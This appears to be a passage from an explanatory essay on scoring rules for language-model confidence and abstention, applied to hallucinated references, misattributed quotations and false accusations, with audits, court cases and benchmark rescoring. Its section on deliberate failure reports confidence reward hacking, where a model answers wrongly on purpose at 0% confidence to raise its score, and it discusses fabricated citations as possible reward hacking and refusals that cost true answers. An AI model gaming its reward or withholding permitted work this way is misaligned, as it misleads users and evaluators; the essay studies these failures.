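The last step uses y² = y, which holds because y is 0 or 1. The bracket contains the Brier loss and a point for being right. Once the model has chosen an answer, q can't change y, so the best q minimises the Brier loss. For the quotation, naming A and honestly reporting 55% confidence scores 0.651 on average. Reporting 100%, equivalent to answering at every threshold, averages 0.55, and reporting 0%, equivalent to always abstaining, averages 0.50.

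Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived this average as a training reward, so that one model could serve users with any tolerance for error. Meteorologists had already found much the same link. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. The governor should evacuate when the probability of the hurricane exceeds the cost of evacuating divided by the loss that evacuating would prevent. Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that the value of a forecast, averaged over all such ratios, equals a standardised form of the Brier score. So the Brier score suits a forecaster who doesn't know who will use the forecast and treats every ratio as equally likely.

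Different users call for different weights, so let w(t) be the weight on threshold t. Raising the stated confidence q changes the expected score at the rate (p − q)w(q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. Stating p honestly therefore gives the best expected score whatever the weights are, provided that none of them is zero. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that a single method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scores and all simple choices between two actions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof of his characterisation. In Gneiting and Raftery's account, equal weights give the Brier score, and weights of 1/(t(1 − t)) give the logarithmic score, which puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. A single error penalty puts all the weight on one threshold.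 Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes the score at one threshold as the component from which proper scores are mixed, apart from scaling and a term that depends only on correctness.

Weight near 1 emphasizes the cases in which a wrong name does serious harm. Suppose the model is 55% sure of A. With equal weights, claiming 100% or 10% lowers the average score by 0.101, since both are 45 points off. With weights of 2t, which rise steadily towards 1, claiming 100% lowers it by 0.172 and claiming 10% lowers it by 0.051. Both rules are strictly proper, so a model that reports its confidence without error would state 55% under either. Real models make errors in reporting their confidence, and the weights determine how much each error lowers the score.

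The choice between partial credit and an error penalty makes no difference at a single threshold, but it matters when the grader averages over thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This subtracts t from every partial-credit score, so averaging it still leads to the Brier score. The usual error penalty, with 1 for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, also divides by 1 − t, which makes the scores larger at high thresholds. Its equal-weight average gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this a Brier-log hybrid. A wrong author named with 99% confidence scores −3.6 under it, compared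 with −0.98 under a reward of correctness minus the Brier loss. Averaging these penalties with equal weights is therefore much harsher on overconfidence, which the designer may not intend.

### Why an honest model still names its best guess

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed rewarding a model with a point for a right answer minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². A model that reports its confidence honestly expects

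$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This average reward is the bracketed term in the threshold average, and it is never negative. It is 0.3025 for naming A at 55% confidence and 0.09 for naming B at 30%. Damani and colleagues proved that stating the true probability that an answer is correct maximizes its average reward, and that among answers given with their true probabilities, the most likely one has the highest average reward. The model should therefore name A and say that it is 55% sure.

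If abstaining earns 0, the reward never favours it. Even a half-remembered reference with a 2% chance of being real earns a tiny positive amount if the model labels it 2%. A proper scoring rule makes the model report its confidence honestly, but doesn't make it withhold the name. Under an error penalty of L = 3, the model would withhold this reference.

Whether that is a defect depends on how the stated confidence is used. A reader who sees "A, 55%" can apply any threshold. Wu and colleagues apply one after the model has answered, replacing the answer with an abstention when its stated confidence is too low. But someone has to apply the threshold, and a reference list has no column for confidence, so a name copied into one loses its percentage.

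A designer who wants the model itself to abstain when it is unsure can award points for "I don't know." If abstaining earns s points, the model does best to abstain whenever p² is below s, that is, whenever p is below the square root of s. A reward of 0.25 sets the threshold at 50%, and the model still names A. A reward of 0.5625 sets it at 75%, and the model abstains. When the model does answer, the proper score still gives it reason to report its confidence honestly, because the reward for abstaining affects only whether it answers.

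Once a model can abstain, its average Brier loss becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of half its attributions and 55% sure of the rest. Its expected loss is 0.09 on the first half and 0.2475 on the second, or 0.169 overall. If it abstains on the second half, its average loss falls to 0.09, although it has learned nothing. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that a model that always abstains has no proper score, because it gives no confidence to score. He recommends reporting coverage next to any calibration figure, and treats such figures as strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage. Coverage varies widely in practice. Among eight models whose published SimpleQA results he rescored, the share of questions not attempted ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%.

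### When failing on purpose pays

Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities. The classical theory assumes that forecasters can't affect the event they predict, such as rain. But when a language model rates its own answer, the event is whether that answer is correct. The model therefore chooses the event by choosing the answer, and it can exploit that choice to raise its score.

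Under the Brier loss alone, with no point for a correct answer, a model that names A and honestly states its confidence has an expected loss of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. It can reduce that loss to zero by attributing the quotation to somebody who obviously didn't say it and stating a confidence of 0%, although that answer is useless. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and the small model they trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone ended up giving almost no right answers.

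Adding a point for a correct answer closes the loophole for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score. The table gives the average reward for each reply to the quotation question when confidence is stated honestly.

| Name given | Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.303 | −0.138 |
| B | 30% | 0.090 | −0.311 |
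| C | 15% | 0.023 | −0.273 |
| Somebody who is certainly wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the certainly wrong name scores highest. C also scores higher than B, so the candidates are also in the wrong order. An honest attempt earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is below zero for any p between 0 and about 0.648, so in that range a deliberate error labelled 0% scores better.

According to Damani and colleagues, a combination is safe only if, at every confidence, the loss for being right exceeds the loss for being wrong by no more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score, the difference at confidence p is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of one point is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A larger correctness reward narrows the range of confidence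 in which failing deliberately scores better, but no finite reward eliminates it.

The Brier score is also safe only when it is weighted correctly against the reward for correctness. If a designer doubles the Brier loss and leaves the reward for correctness at 1, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1), and a model scores higher by failing on purpose whenever p is below one half. Tan and colleagues include this version among the rewards that a model can exploit.

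They also prove that an average of error penalties over weighted thresholds is always safe, as long as the average is finite. At any single threshold, a certainly wrong answer labelled 0% counts as an abstention and earns 0, while an honest model answers only when it expects to earn more than 0. Averaging can't reverse that. The proof doesn't cover the logarithmic score, because its weights grow so fast near zero that the average is infinite. Limiting the confidences a model may state solves this. If they must lie between 1/203 and 202/203, roughly 0.5% and 99.5%, a reward for correctness of ln 202, or about 5.3 points, is enough. Wu and colleagues' truncated logarithmic reward has the same form.

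The loophole looks less perverse than its name suggests if the goal is fewer invented sources, because a deliberate error needn't be an invented author. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, the model can get the same 0 points by abstaining with a confidence of 0%, and Tan and colleagues saw a trained model reply "Unknown" in this way. Correctness plus the logarithmic score then works like an error penalty with a threshold of about 65%. But nobody chose that threshold, and the model gets the same reward whether it answers "I don't know" or makes up a name and labels it 0%.

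## When a wrong name costs more than a missing one

A chatbot does almost no damage by crediting a proverb to the wrong philosopher, but it can end someone's career by wrongly naming them as a criminal. A scoring rule with a single error penalty deducts the same number of points for both mistakes. A grader can instead vary the penalty L by question. For each of three invented penalties, the table gives the threshold t and the average score for giving a name at three levels of confidence.

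| What the model names | L | t | Score at 85% | Score at 95% | Score at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author of a proverb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The source of a scholarly claim | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| The person behind a crime | 99 | 0.99 | −14.0 | −4.0 | 0.50 |

A model that is 95% sure should give the name in the first two cases and withhold it in the third, although it is equally well informed in all three.

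The penalties are illustrative, not measured. L = 4 means that one false reference does as much harm as four correct ones do good, and L = 99 means the same for one false accusation and 99 true ones. The second penalty is stricter than the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies an L of about 10 and a threshold of about 91%. A chatbot can't imprison anyone, which argues for a lower penalty than a court would use, but it can repeat an accusation to thousands of users without giving the accused a chance to respond, which argues for a higher one.

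### Different names, different penalties

The penalty can also differ between possible answers to the same question. Imagine that a user pastes in a cruel anonymous letter about flood victims and asks who wrote it. The model gives a 50% chance to a retired teacher who still lives in the town, 45% to a newspaper columnist who died decades ago, and 5% to anybody else. A false accusation would hurt the teacher far more, so let L be 9 for her and 0.5 for him. If candidate i is right with probability p<sub>i</sub> and carries a penalty of L<sub>i</sub>, giving that name scores on average

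$$V_i = p_i - L_i(1-p_i).$$

The model may also have information less specific than a name. Suppose it assigns a 98% probability to a particular newspaper having printed the letter in the 1970s. That information is less useful to the user, so it earns perhaps 0.3 points if it is right and loses one point if it is wrong.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average score |
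|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 50% | 1 | −9 | −4.00 |
| The columnist | 45% | 1 | −0.5 | 0.18 |
| The newspaper and decade | 98% | 0.3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | – | 0 |

The teacher is the most probable author but by far the worst name to give. Her threshold is 90% and the columnist's is 33%, and only the columnist's probability meets his threshold. But naming him comes close to deceiving the user, because readers take a name to be the model's best guess and he is only its second most probable candidate. A model that always chose this way would also keep shifting blame onto dead people. A designer who cares about honesty could let the model name only its most probable candidate. The model would then choose between that name, a vaguer answer and no answer.

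The vaguer answer scores highest here anyway. It is almost certainly true and endangers nobody, and the user learns which archive to search. In general, suppose a partial answer is right with probability r, earns v points when right and loses k points when wrong. It has a higher expected score than abstaining if r is above k/(k + v), which is 77% in this example. For a half-remembered reference, the partial answer might be the decade and the research group. For an admission of wrongdoing, it might be "an unnamed official" and the publication that quoted the admission.

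Some partial answers are still dangerous, though. "The town's only dentist" identifies one person as surely as a name does. Others, such as "somebody in the twentieth century", are nearly always right but useless, so a grader that gave every true partial answer the same credit would reward empty replies. Somebody has to judge how far each answer narrows the search and give credit accordingly. AA-Omniscience avoids this difficulty by scoring partial answers 0, the same as abstaining, so it creates no incentive to give them instead.

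### Why a single penalty fails

Suppose a benchmark has 99 questions about proverbs, each with a true L of 1, and one question about a crime, with a true L of 99. A grader who wants a single penalty might use the average, 1.98, which sets the confidence threshold at about 66%. A model that follows it will withhold a proverb's author when it is 60% sure and name a criminal when it is 70% sure. Both decisions are wrong under the true penalties. The accusation earns an average of 0.11 points under the single penalty but loses 29 under the true one. Raising L to 99 for every question would prevent that accusation, but the model would then refuse to name most books' authors.

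Somebody who takes account of the harm to the person named, such as the developer, a regulator or a court, has to set the penalty for a wrong name. A user who asks for a suspect's name benefits from a right answer, while a wrong one harms somebody outside the conversation who may never learn of it. Economists call this an externality. Wu and colleagues would let each user choose a tolerance for error, which suits a student looking for references but doesn't account for harm to a person the model might accuse. Human raters who compare two answers can overlook the same harm.

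### Testing a 99% threshold

A developer who sets a threshold of 99% also has to check that the model meets it. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting n independent answers right in a row would be 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The developer therefore needs about 300 error-free answers to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If one answer is wrong, the requirement rises to 473 answers. A threshold of 80% requires only 14 error-free answers, and a threshold of 50% requires five.

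Even a model with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 299 answers without a mistake. Each answer must name somebody for wrongdoing, and the developer must know whether each one is correct. If the model abstains on 90% of such questions, the developer must write about 3,000 of them to get enough answers. The questions should also concern different people, because errors about the same person tend to occur together.

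A low error rate doesn't prove that the model follows the threshold either. Suppose 280 of the 300 answers concern famous convictions, where the model's confidence is close to 100%, and its confidence in each of the other 20 is only 95%. It should have withheld all 20, but it has a 36% chance of getting every one right. On average, it would make one error in 300 answers, which is below 1%. The developer would have to test the less confident answers separately to find the violations, and there may be few such answers.

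### The cost of false references

Two large audits published in 2026 measured how many false references reach scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They searched for each title in two scholarly indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some titles failed to match even before chatbots existed, usually because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier failure rate. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The method can't identify which individual references are false.

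The other audit, a 2026 letter in The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues titled *Fabricated citations*, flagged individual references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the audit found that 4,046 of 97.1 million references were fabricated, and that these appeared in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

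For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025, twice what the Lancet audit flagged in the same archive over three years. Much of the gap is probably because the Lancet audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to its records, and an invented paper has no record of its own. According to Practical Neurology, the audit's validation estimated how many flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications the audit missed. Zhao and colleagues assume that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old level, so any rise in those failures would inflate their estimate.

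Neither audit proves that a chatbot produced a given reference. The Lancet audit lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues find more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggests heavier use of language models, which makes chatbots a likely cause of much of the increase.

To see who was credited, Zhao and colleagues compared the author names in arXiv references with the profiles of real researchers. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone. When they did match, the credited scholars had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those in comparable real references. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, which the researchers call suggestive. The skew towards prominent scholars also appears when the suggested papers are real. *Detecting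 and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a study in which GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 papers. About 90% of the suggested references that existed were among the top 10% most-cited papers in their field.

This harm is easy to leave out of L because almost nobody reports it. A prominent scholar who receives credit for a nonexistent paper has little reason to complain, and the people whose work deserved the citation don't know they lost it.

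False references also tend to stay in the literature. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, and doctors' clinical guidelines often draw on reviews. Topaz warned in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that doctors could choose treatments based on studies that never existed. Neither audit traced harm to a patient, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured. It is still a reason to set L higher for a reference in a medical review than for one in a student's reading list.

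The problem extends beyond medicine. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes a follow-up by the same team, which flagged 1,135 references in 619 of 500,000 science and engineering papers. Experts reviewed a sample of 400 and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. Just 27 papers contained more than a third of the flagged references. Editors could find papers like those fairly easily, but most of the others had only one or two false references.

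### False citations in court

Courts often penalize people who rely on false citations. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions involving material invented by generative AI, usually false citations. In nearly all of them, the court found or implied that someone had relied on the invented material. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill. It had held 1,398 in early May.

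By Vaquill's count, American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. We can't calculate an error rate from these figures because nobody knows how many filings used AI without being challenged. They also include cases where the court only issued a warning. Among the entries that recorded a sum of money, the median was $3,000. If penalties of that size deter lawyers from filing unchecked citations, the effect isn't yet visible in the number of cases.

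Some of the harm still falls on other people. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned in January 2026 that false citations could harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Judges make these errors too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts how a law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used an AI tool on an order against a state law. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. The people challenging the law had to continue without the injunction, although they hadn't written the earlier order.

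### False statements about named people

Several people have sued over false accusations that chatbots made about them. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for 22 statements, including that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. He says that Google's systems fabricated the statements and invented sources for them. Google does not argue that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At that stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

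Other false statements attach real events to the wrong person. In Germany, Google's AI Mode told people searching for a local doctor about criminal proceedings that involved another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google in late August 2026, and in mid-September Google said it would take no action. On 24 September a court in Aachen ordered the company to stop spreading the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court made the order without hearing from Google, which can still challenge it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

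Google's AI Overviews described the author James Keene as a murderer of three women who was serving a life sentence. Keene, who had served 17 months for a marijuana offence, is seeking at least $250 million. 世界新聞網's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that on 14 September 2026 a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others and allowed Keene to file an amended complaint.

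The first well-known case of this kind ended in the developer's favour. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and Walters hadn't proved any damage. On this reasoning, the harm from a false statement depends partly on whether the reader believes it. Adams notes that a plaintiff in Delaware needn't show that a reader believed the claim, which makes the law there less favourable to developers.

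L can't be estimated reliably from these cases, because the sums plaintiffs demand are opening positions and most of the courts haven't yet decided whether anyone must pay. The cases do show that the harm is real and that complaining to the developer doesn't always stop it.

### The cost of withholding a true name

In 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, found that ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI, but 報新聞 reports that he never sued. A model that refused to name anyone in connection with the scandal would have spared Hood a false accusation, but it would also have denied him credit for exposing the bribes and protected the people who paid them.

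The error penalty L is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the value of a right one, so it can include the benefit of a correct name to people other than the user. Suppose a false accusation does 99 units of harm and a true one is worth 1 unit to the user. Then L is 99, and the model should give a name only if it is more than 99% sure. If holding the right person to account is worth another 10 units to everybody else, the total value is 11, L falls to 9 and the threshold falls to 90%. On 1,000 such questions where the model is 95% sure, staying silent withholds about 950 true names to avoid about 50 false accusations. The harm avoided outweighs the value lost if L is 99, but not if it is 9. A designer who counts the harm to third parties but not the benefit to them will make the model too cautious.

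Abstaining would prevent false credit, but it can also distort who gets credit. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 reproduced references more accurately for highly cited papers, so a model held to a strict threshold would tend to name famous authors and omit obscure ones. Prominent scholars could still end up with most of the mentions. Partial answers would help, since a model that can't name an author may still be able to describe the work well enough for a reader to find it.

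A journalist who checks every name before printing it may want even a name that has only a 40% chance of being right, but the model usually can't distinguish that journalist from someone who will post the name online without checking it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should handle uncertainty. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, expressing uncertainty is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong, as Kalai and colleagues note. The first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

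This ranking rules out binary grading, but it doesn't set a threshold. A wrong answer ranks below an abstention whenever L is above 0. With L = 0.01, the model should answer when it is more than about 1% sure, and with L = 99, only when it is more than 99% sure. Both policies are consistent with the ranking. Adding hedged answers to the ranking doesn't set a threshold either, because it still doesn't specify how much worse a hedged accusation is than silence.

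Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, puts more weight on stated confidence. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This resembles the aim of a proper scoring rule and has the same gap, because "There is a 50% chance that this retired teacher wrote the letter" may be perfectly calibrated and still name someone who didn't write it.

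Other parts of the constitution partly fill that gap. They include instructions for Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it affects, and to treat excessive caution as a real drawback. Those are the right considerations for choosing L, and they extend to people outside the conversation. But the constitution gives no numbers and leaves the weighing to Claude's judgement.

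Any fixed penalty would be wrong for most questions, which is a good reason to avoid a single number. But without one, outsiders can't check whether a model complies. A model could name a suspect at 70% confidence or wait for 99%, and arguably follow either document in both cases. A developer could make the guidance testable by publishing a threshold for a few narrow categories, starting with accusing living people of crimes.

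## What models do when asked for a reference from memory

OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it names a source, so researchers have to infer each model's threshold from its behavior. The 26-model study by Topaz and colleagues helps because it counts refusals separately from errors, which lets researchers score its results under any penalty L.

The models were given 69 biomedical passages, each with a reference missing, and had to supply it from memory. In 50 passages the missing reference was a fabricated one that the team had earlier found in print, and in the other 19 it was real. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026.

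The team searched for each title in four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), checked every close match by hand, and sorted 24,518 replies into four classes.

| Class | What the model supplied | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title of a real paper and at least one identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title of a real paper but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
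| Fabricated | A title that none of the indexes lists | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

The five models first released in 2026 did better, fabricating 35.3% of their replies, though their training data also extends later. Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. When a developer had several sizes of model in the test, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. Only 0.1% of identifiers overlapped with those of fabricated references already in print, so the models were mostly inventing new references, not recalling old false ones.

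Only two models, both from Anthropic, declined often. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, and these replies stated that the model couldn't supply reliable details. Every other model declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did. Opus 4.8 also had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all replies. But it gave a reference in fewer than half of its replies, and 21.3% of those references were fabricated.

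Even in the verifiable references, models often invented coauthors, and only 51.7% of the author lists were right. If a grader scored the author list as a separate field with L = 1, giving a list would earn about 0.03 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 28.7% of its lists right, would lose an average of 0.43 points per list.

### Scoring the 26-model study

Topaz and colleagues don't report net scores, but some can be calculated from their percentages. Suppose first that any real paper counts as right, whatever its other details, and only an invented paper counts as wrong. Per 100 prompts, Opus 4.8 then has 37.7 right answers, 10.2 wrong ones and 52.1 abstentions. Sonnet 4.5 invented 13.0 papers and declined fewer than three times, so it named at least 84 real ones, which is the figure used in the table.

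| Error penalty L | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.5 | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 84 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 71 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 32 | 0 |
| 9 | −54 | −33 | 0 |
| 17 | −136 | −137 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 scores higher than always abstaining only when L is below about 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 only when L is below about 6.5. Opus 4.8 overtakes Sonnet 4.5 only near L = 17, where always abstaining would beat both by a wide margin. Opus 4.8 is therefore never the best of the three options, even though it is the model with the lowest fabrication rate. Per 100 prompts, it invented about three fewer papers than Sonnet 4.5 but also named about 46 fewer real ones.

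Opus 4.8's frequent refusals also didn't make its remaining answers especially reliable. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it gave, compared with about 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which answered almost everything. The two models may have stored different papers, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 declined the wrong prompts.

Under a strict definition, a reference counts as right only if the title, identifier, journal, year and authors are all correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did best by this rule, with 54.6% of replies right, and breaks even near L = 1.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 48.1%, breaks even just below L = 1. Sonnet 4.5 had every field right in only 19.9% of replies, so its break-even point drops from about 6.5 under the loose definition to about 0.25. The definition of "wrong" can therefore matter as much as the penalty. At L = 1, Sonnet 4.5's replies score more than 70 points per 100 prompts under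 the loose definition and less than −55 under the strict one.

A compromise would give 1 point for a perfect reference, 0 for a real paper with faulty details and −L for an invented paper. Under this rule, Sonnet 4.5 breaks even near L = 1.5. The appropriate rule depends on how someone uses the reference. The loose rule works fairly well for a reader who looks up the paper, because the database record will list the right coauthors. The strict rule works better for an author who pastes the reference straight into a manuscript, because the invented coauthors go into print.

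These scores are rough. The researchers sampled some models more heavily than others and didn't give every model all the passages. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's fabrication rate is 6.3% to 14.4%, which puts its break-even point between about 2.3 and 6.6 if its refusal rate stays the same. The crossing near L = 17 is even less certain because it depends on a gap of 2.8 percentage points between two fabrication rates. If Opus 4.8's true rate were higher than Sonnet 4.5's, Opus 4.8 would never overtake Sonnet 4.5.

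The prompts also required complete references, which discouraged models from omitting uncertain fields. Nobody checked whether the papers supported the passages, so under the loose rule a model could score well by naming any famous paper in roughly the right research area. The prompts stated no penalty, so the models couldn't adapt to one.

### Requests that bring out invented references

Researchers have also found high rates outside biomedicine and with other methods. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Researchers have since mostly studied what makes the rate rise or fall.

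Whether models cite sources depends partly on whether the user asks for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models questions from four academic fields. When the prompts didn't request references, 3,030 replies contained no formal citation. When they did, the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models that declined often in the biomedical study.

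Naser also describes a model that held back by writing shorter lists. On the same prompts, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824 references, of which 4,282 were real, and GPT-5-mini gave 3,555, of which 3,149 were real. The newer model supplied 1,133 fewer real references and 3,136 fewer fabricated ones, so it scores higher whenever L is above about 0.36. Unlike Opus 4.8, it lost few real references for each fabricated one it avoided. A check of 75 references that the automatic marking classed as fabricated found that eight existed, so the true error rates are probably a little lower.

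Models don't usually shorten the list when the request gets harder. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, researchers asked four models for exactly five references per question, then repeated the request with a limit on the year of publication. The share of references they could match to real papers fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Both models still gave five references per reply, nearly all dated within the limit, so a reader would have to search for the papers to notice the drop.

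The number of references requested also matters. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that. A user who asks for 15 references will therefore also get the ones the model recalls least accurately.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the effect of the request more directly, with 900 questions about law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. The main analysis covered 12 versions of openly available models. Three were base models, which had only been pretrained, and nine were trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer.

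When the prompt contained only the question, 34.2% of the further-trained models' replies included a fabricated citation. Asking for at least two citations raised this to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, mainly because they stopped citing anything. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more.

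This could mean that training rewarded models for looking well sourced. Naboulsi found some support for that idea using a simple automatic judge that could assess how many citations a reply had and how plausible they looked, but not whether they existed. The judge rated the further-trained model's reply above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both replies had the same number of citations, so the judge was mostly rewarding quantity. But Naboulsi concedes that training a model to follow instructions would produce the same results, because the model would supply two citations when told to, whether or not it had them. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training.

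A single sentence in the prompt had a large effect in the other direction. It told the models to say plainly if they weren't certain a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". The table shows the share of replies with a fabricated citation, for base and further-trained models combined.

| Type of question | Question alone | With permission to be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
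| Well-known source | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure source | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| No correct source | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The sentence also suppressed some good citations. The share of replies that cited anything fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Together, these figures imply that, per 100 replies, about 22 fewer had a fabricated citation and about 13 or 14 fewer had citations that raised no such problem. If each reply of the second kind is worth a point, the sentence is worth adding whenever L is above about 0.6. It helped some models far more than others.

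The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons. Naboulsi used a language model to judge most of the citations, and in a hand-checked sample that model caught 78% of the fabricated ones. One person did all the hand checking. The study also tested no proprietary models, and the largest model it tested had 72 billion parameters, so the sentence may work differently on the leading systems.

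### Naming the author of a quotation

A quotation is a cleaner test of attribution than a reference because the model only has to supply one name. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who wrote each of 7,964 quotations, without search and with extended reasoning off or at its minimum. The quoted authors were Black and white men and women in equal numbers, matched for fame by how many Google results their names returned. The prompt asked for the author and didn't mention declining as an option.

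Averaging the rates for the four groups gives the share of replies that named nobody, and the rest of the table follows from it.

| Model | Right author | No author | Wrong author | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 13.0% | 60.3% | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.5% | 11.0% | 66.5% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.7% | 25.5% | 72.8% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.1 was the most accurate of the three models, but it named the wrong person more than twice as often as the right one. At L = 1, it loses about 34 points per 100 quotations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, offered a name three times out of four, and only about one in 44 of those names was right. The stronger models did much better on biomedical references, partly because any real paper could count as verifiable, while a quotation has only one right answer.

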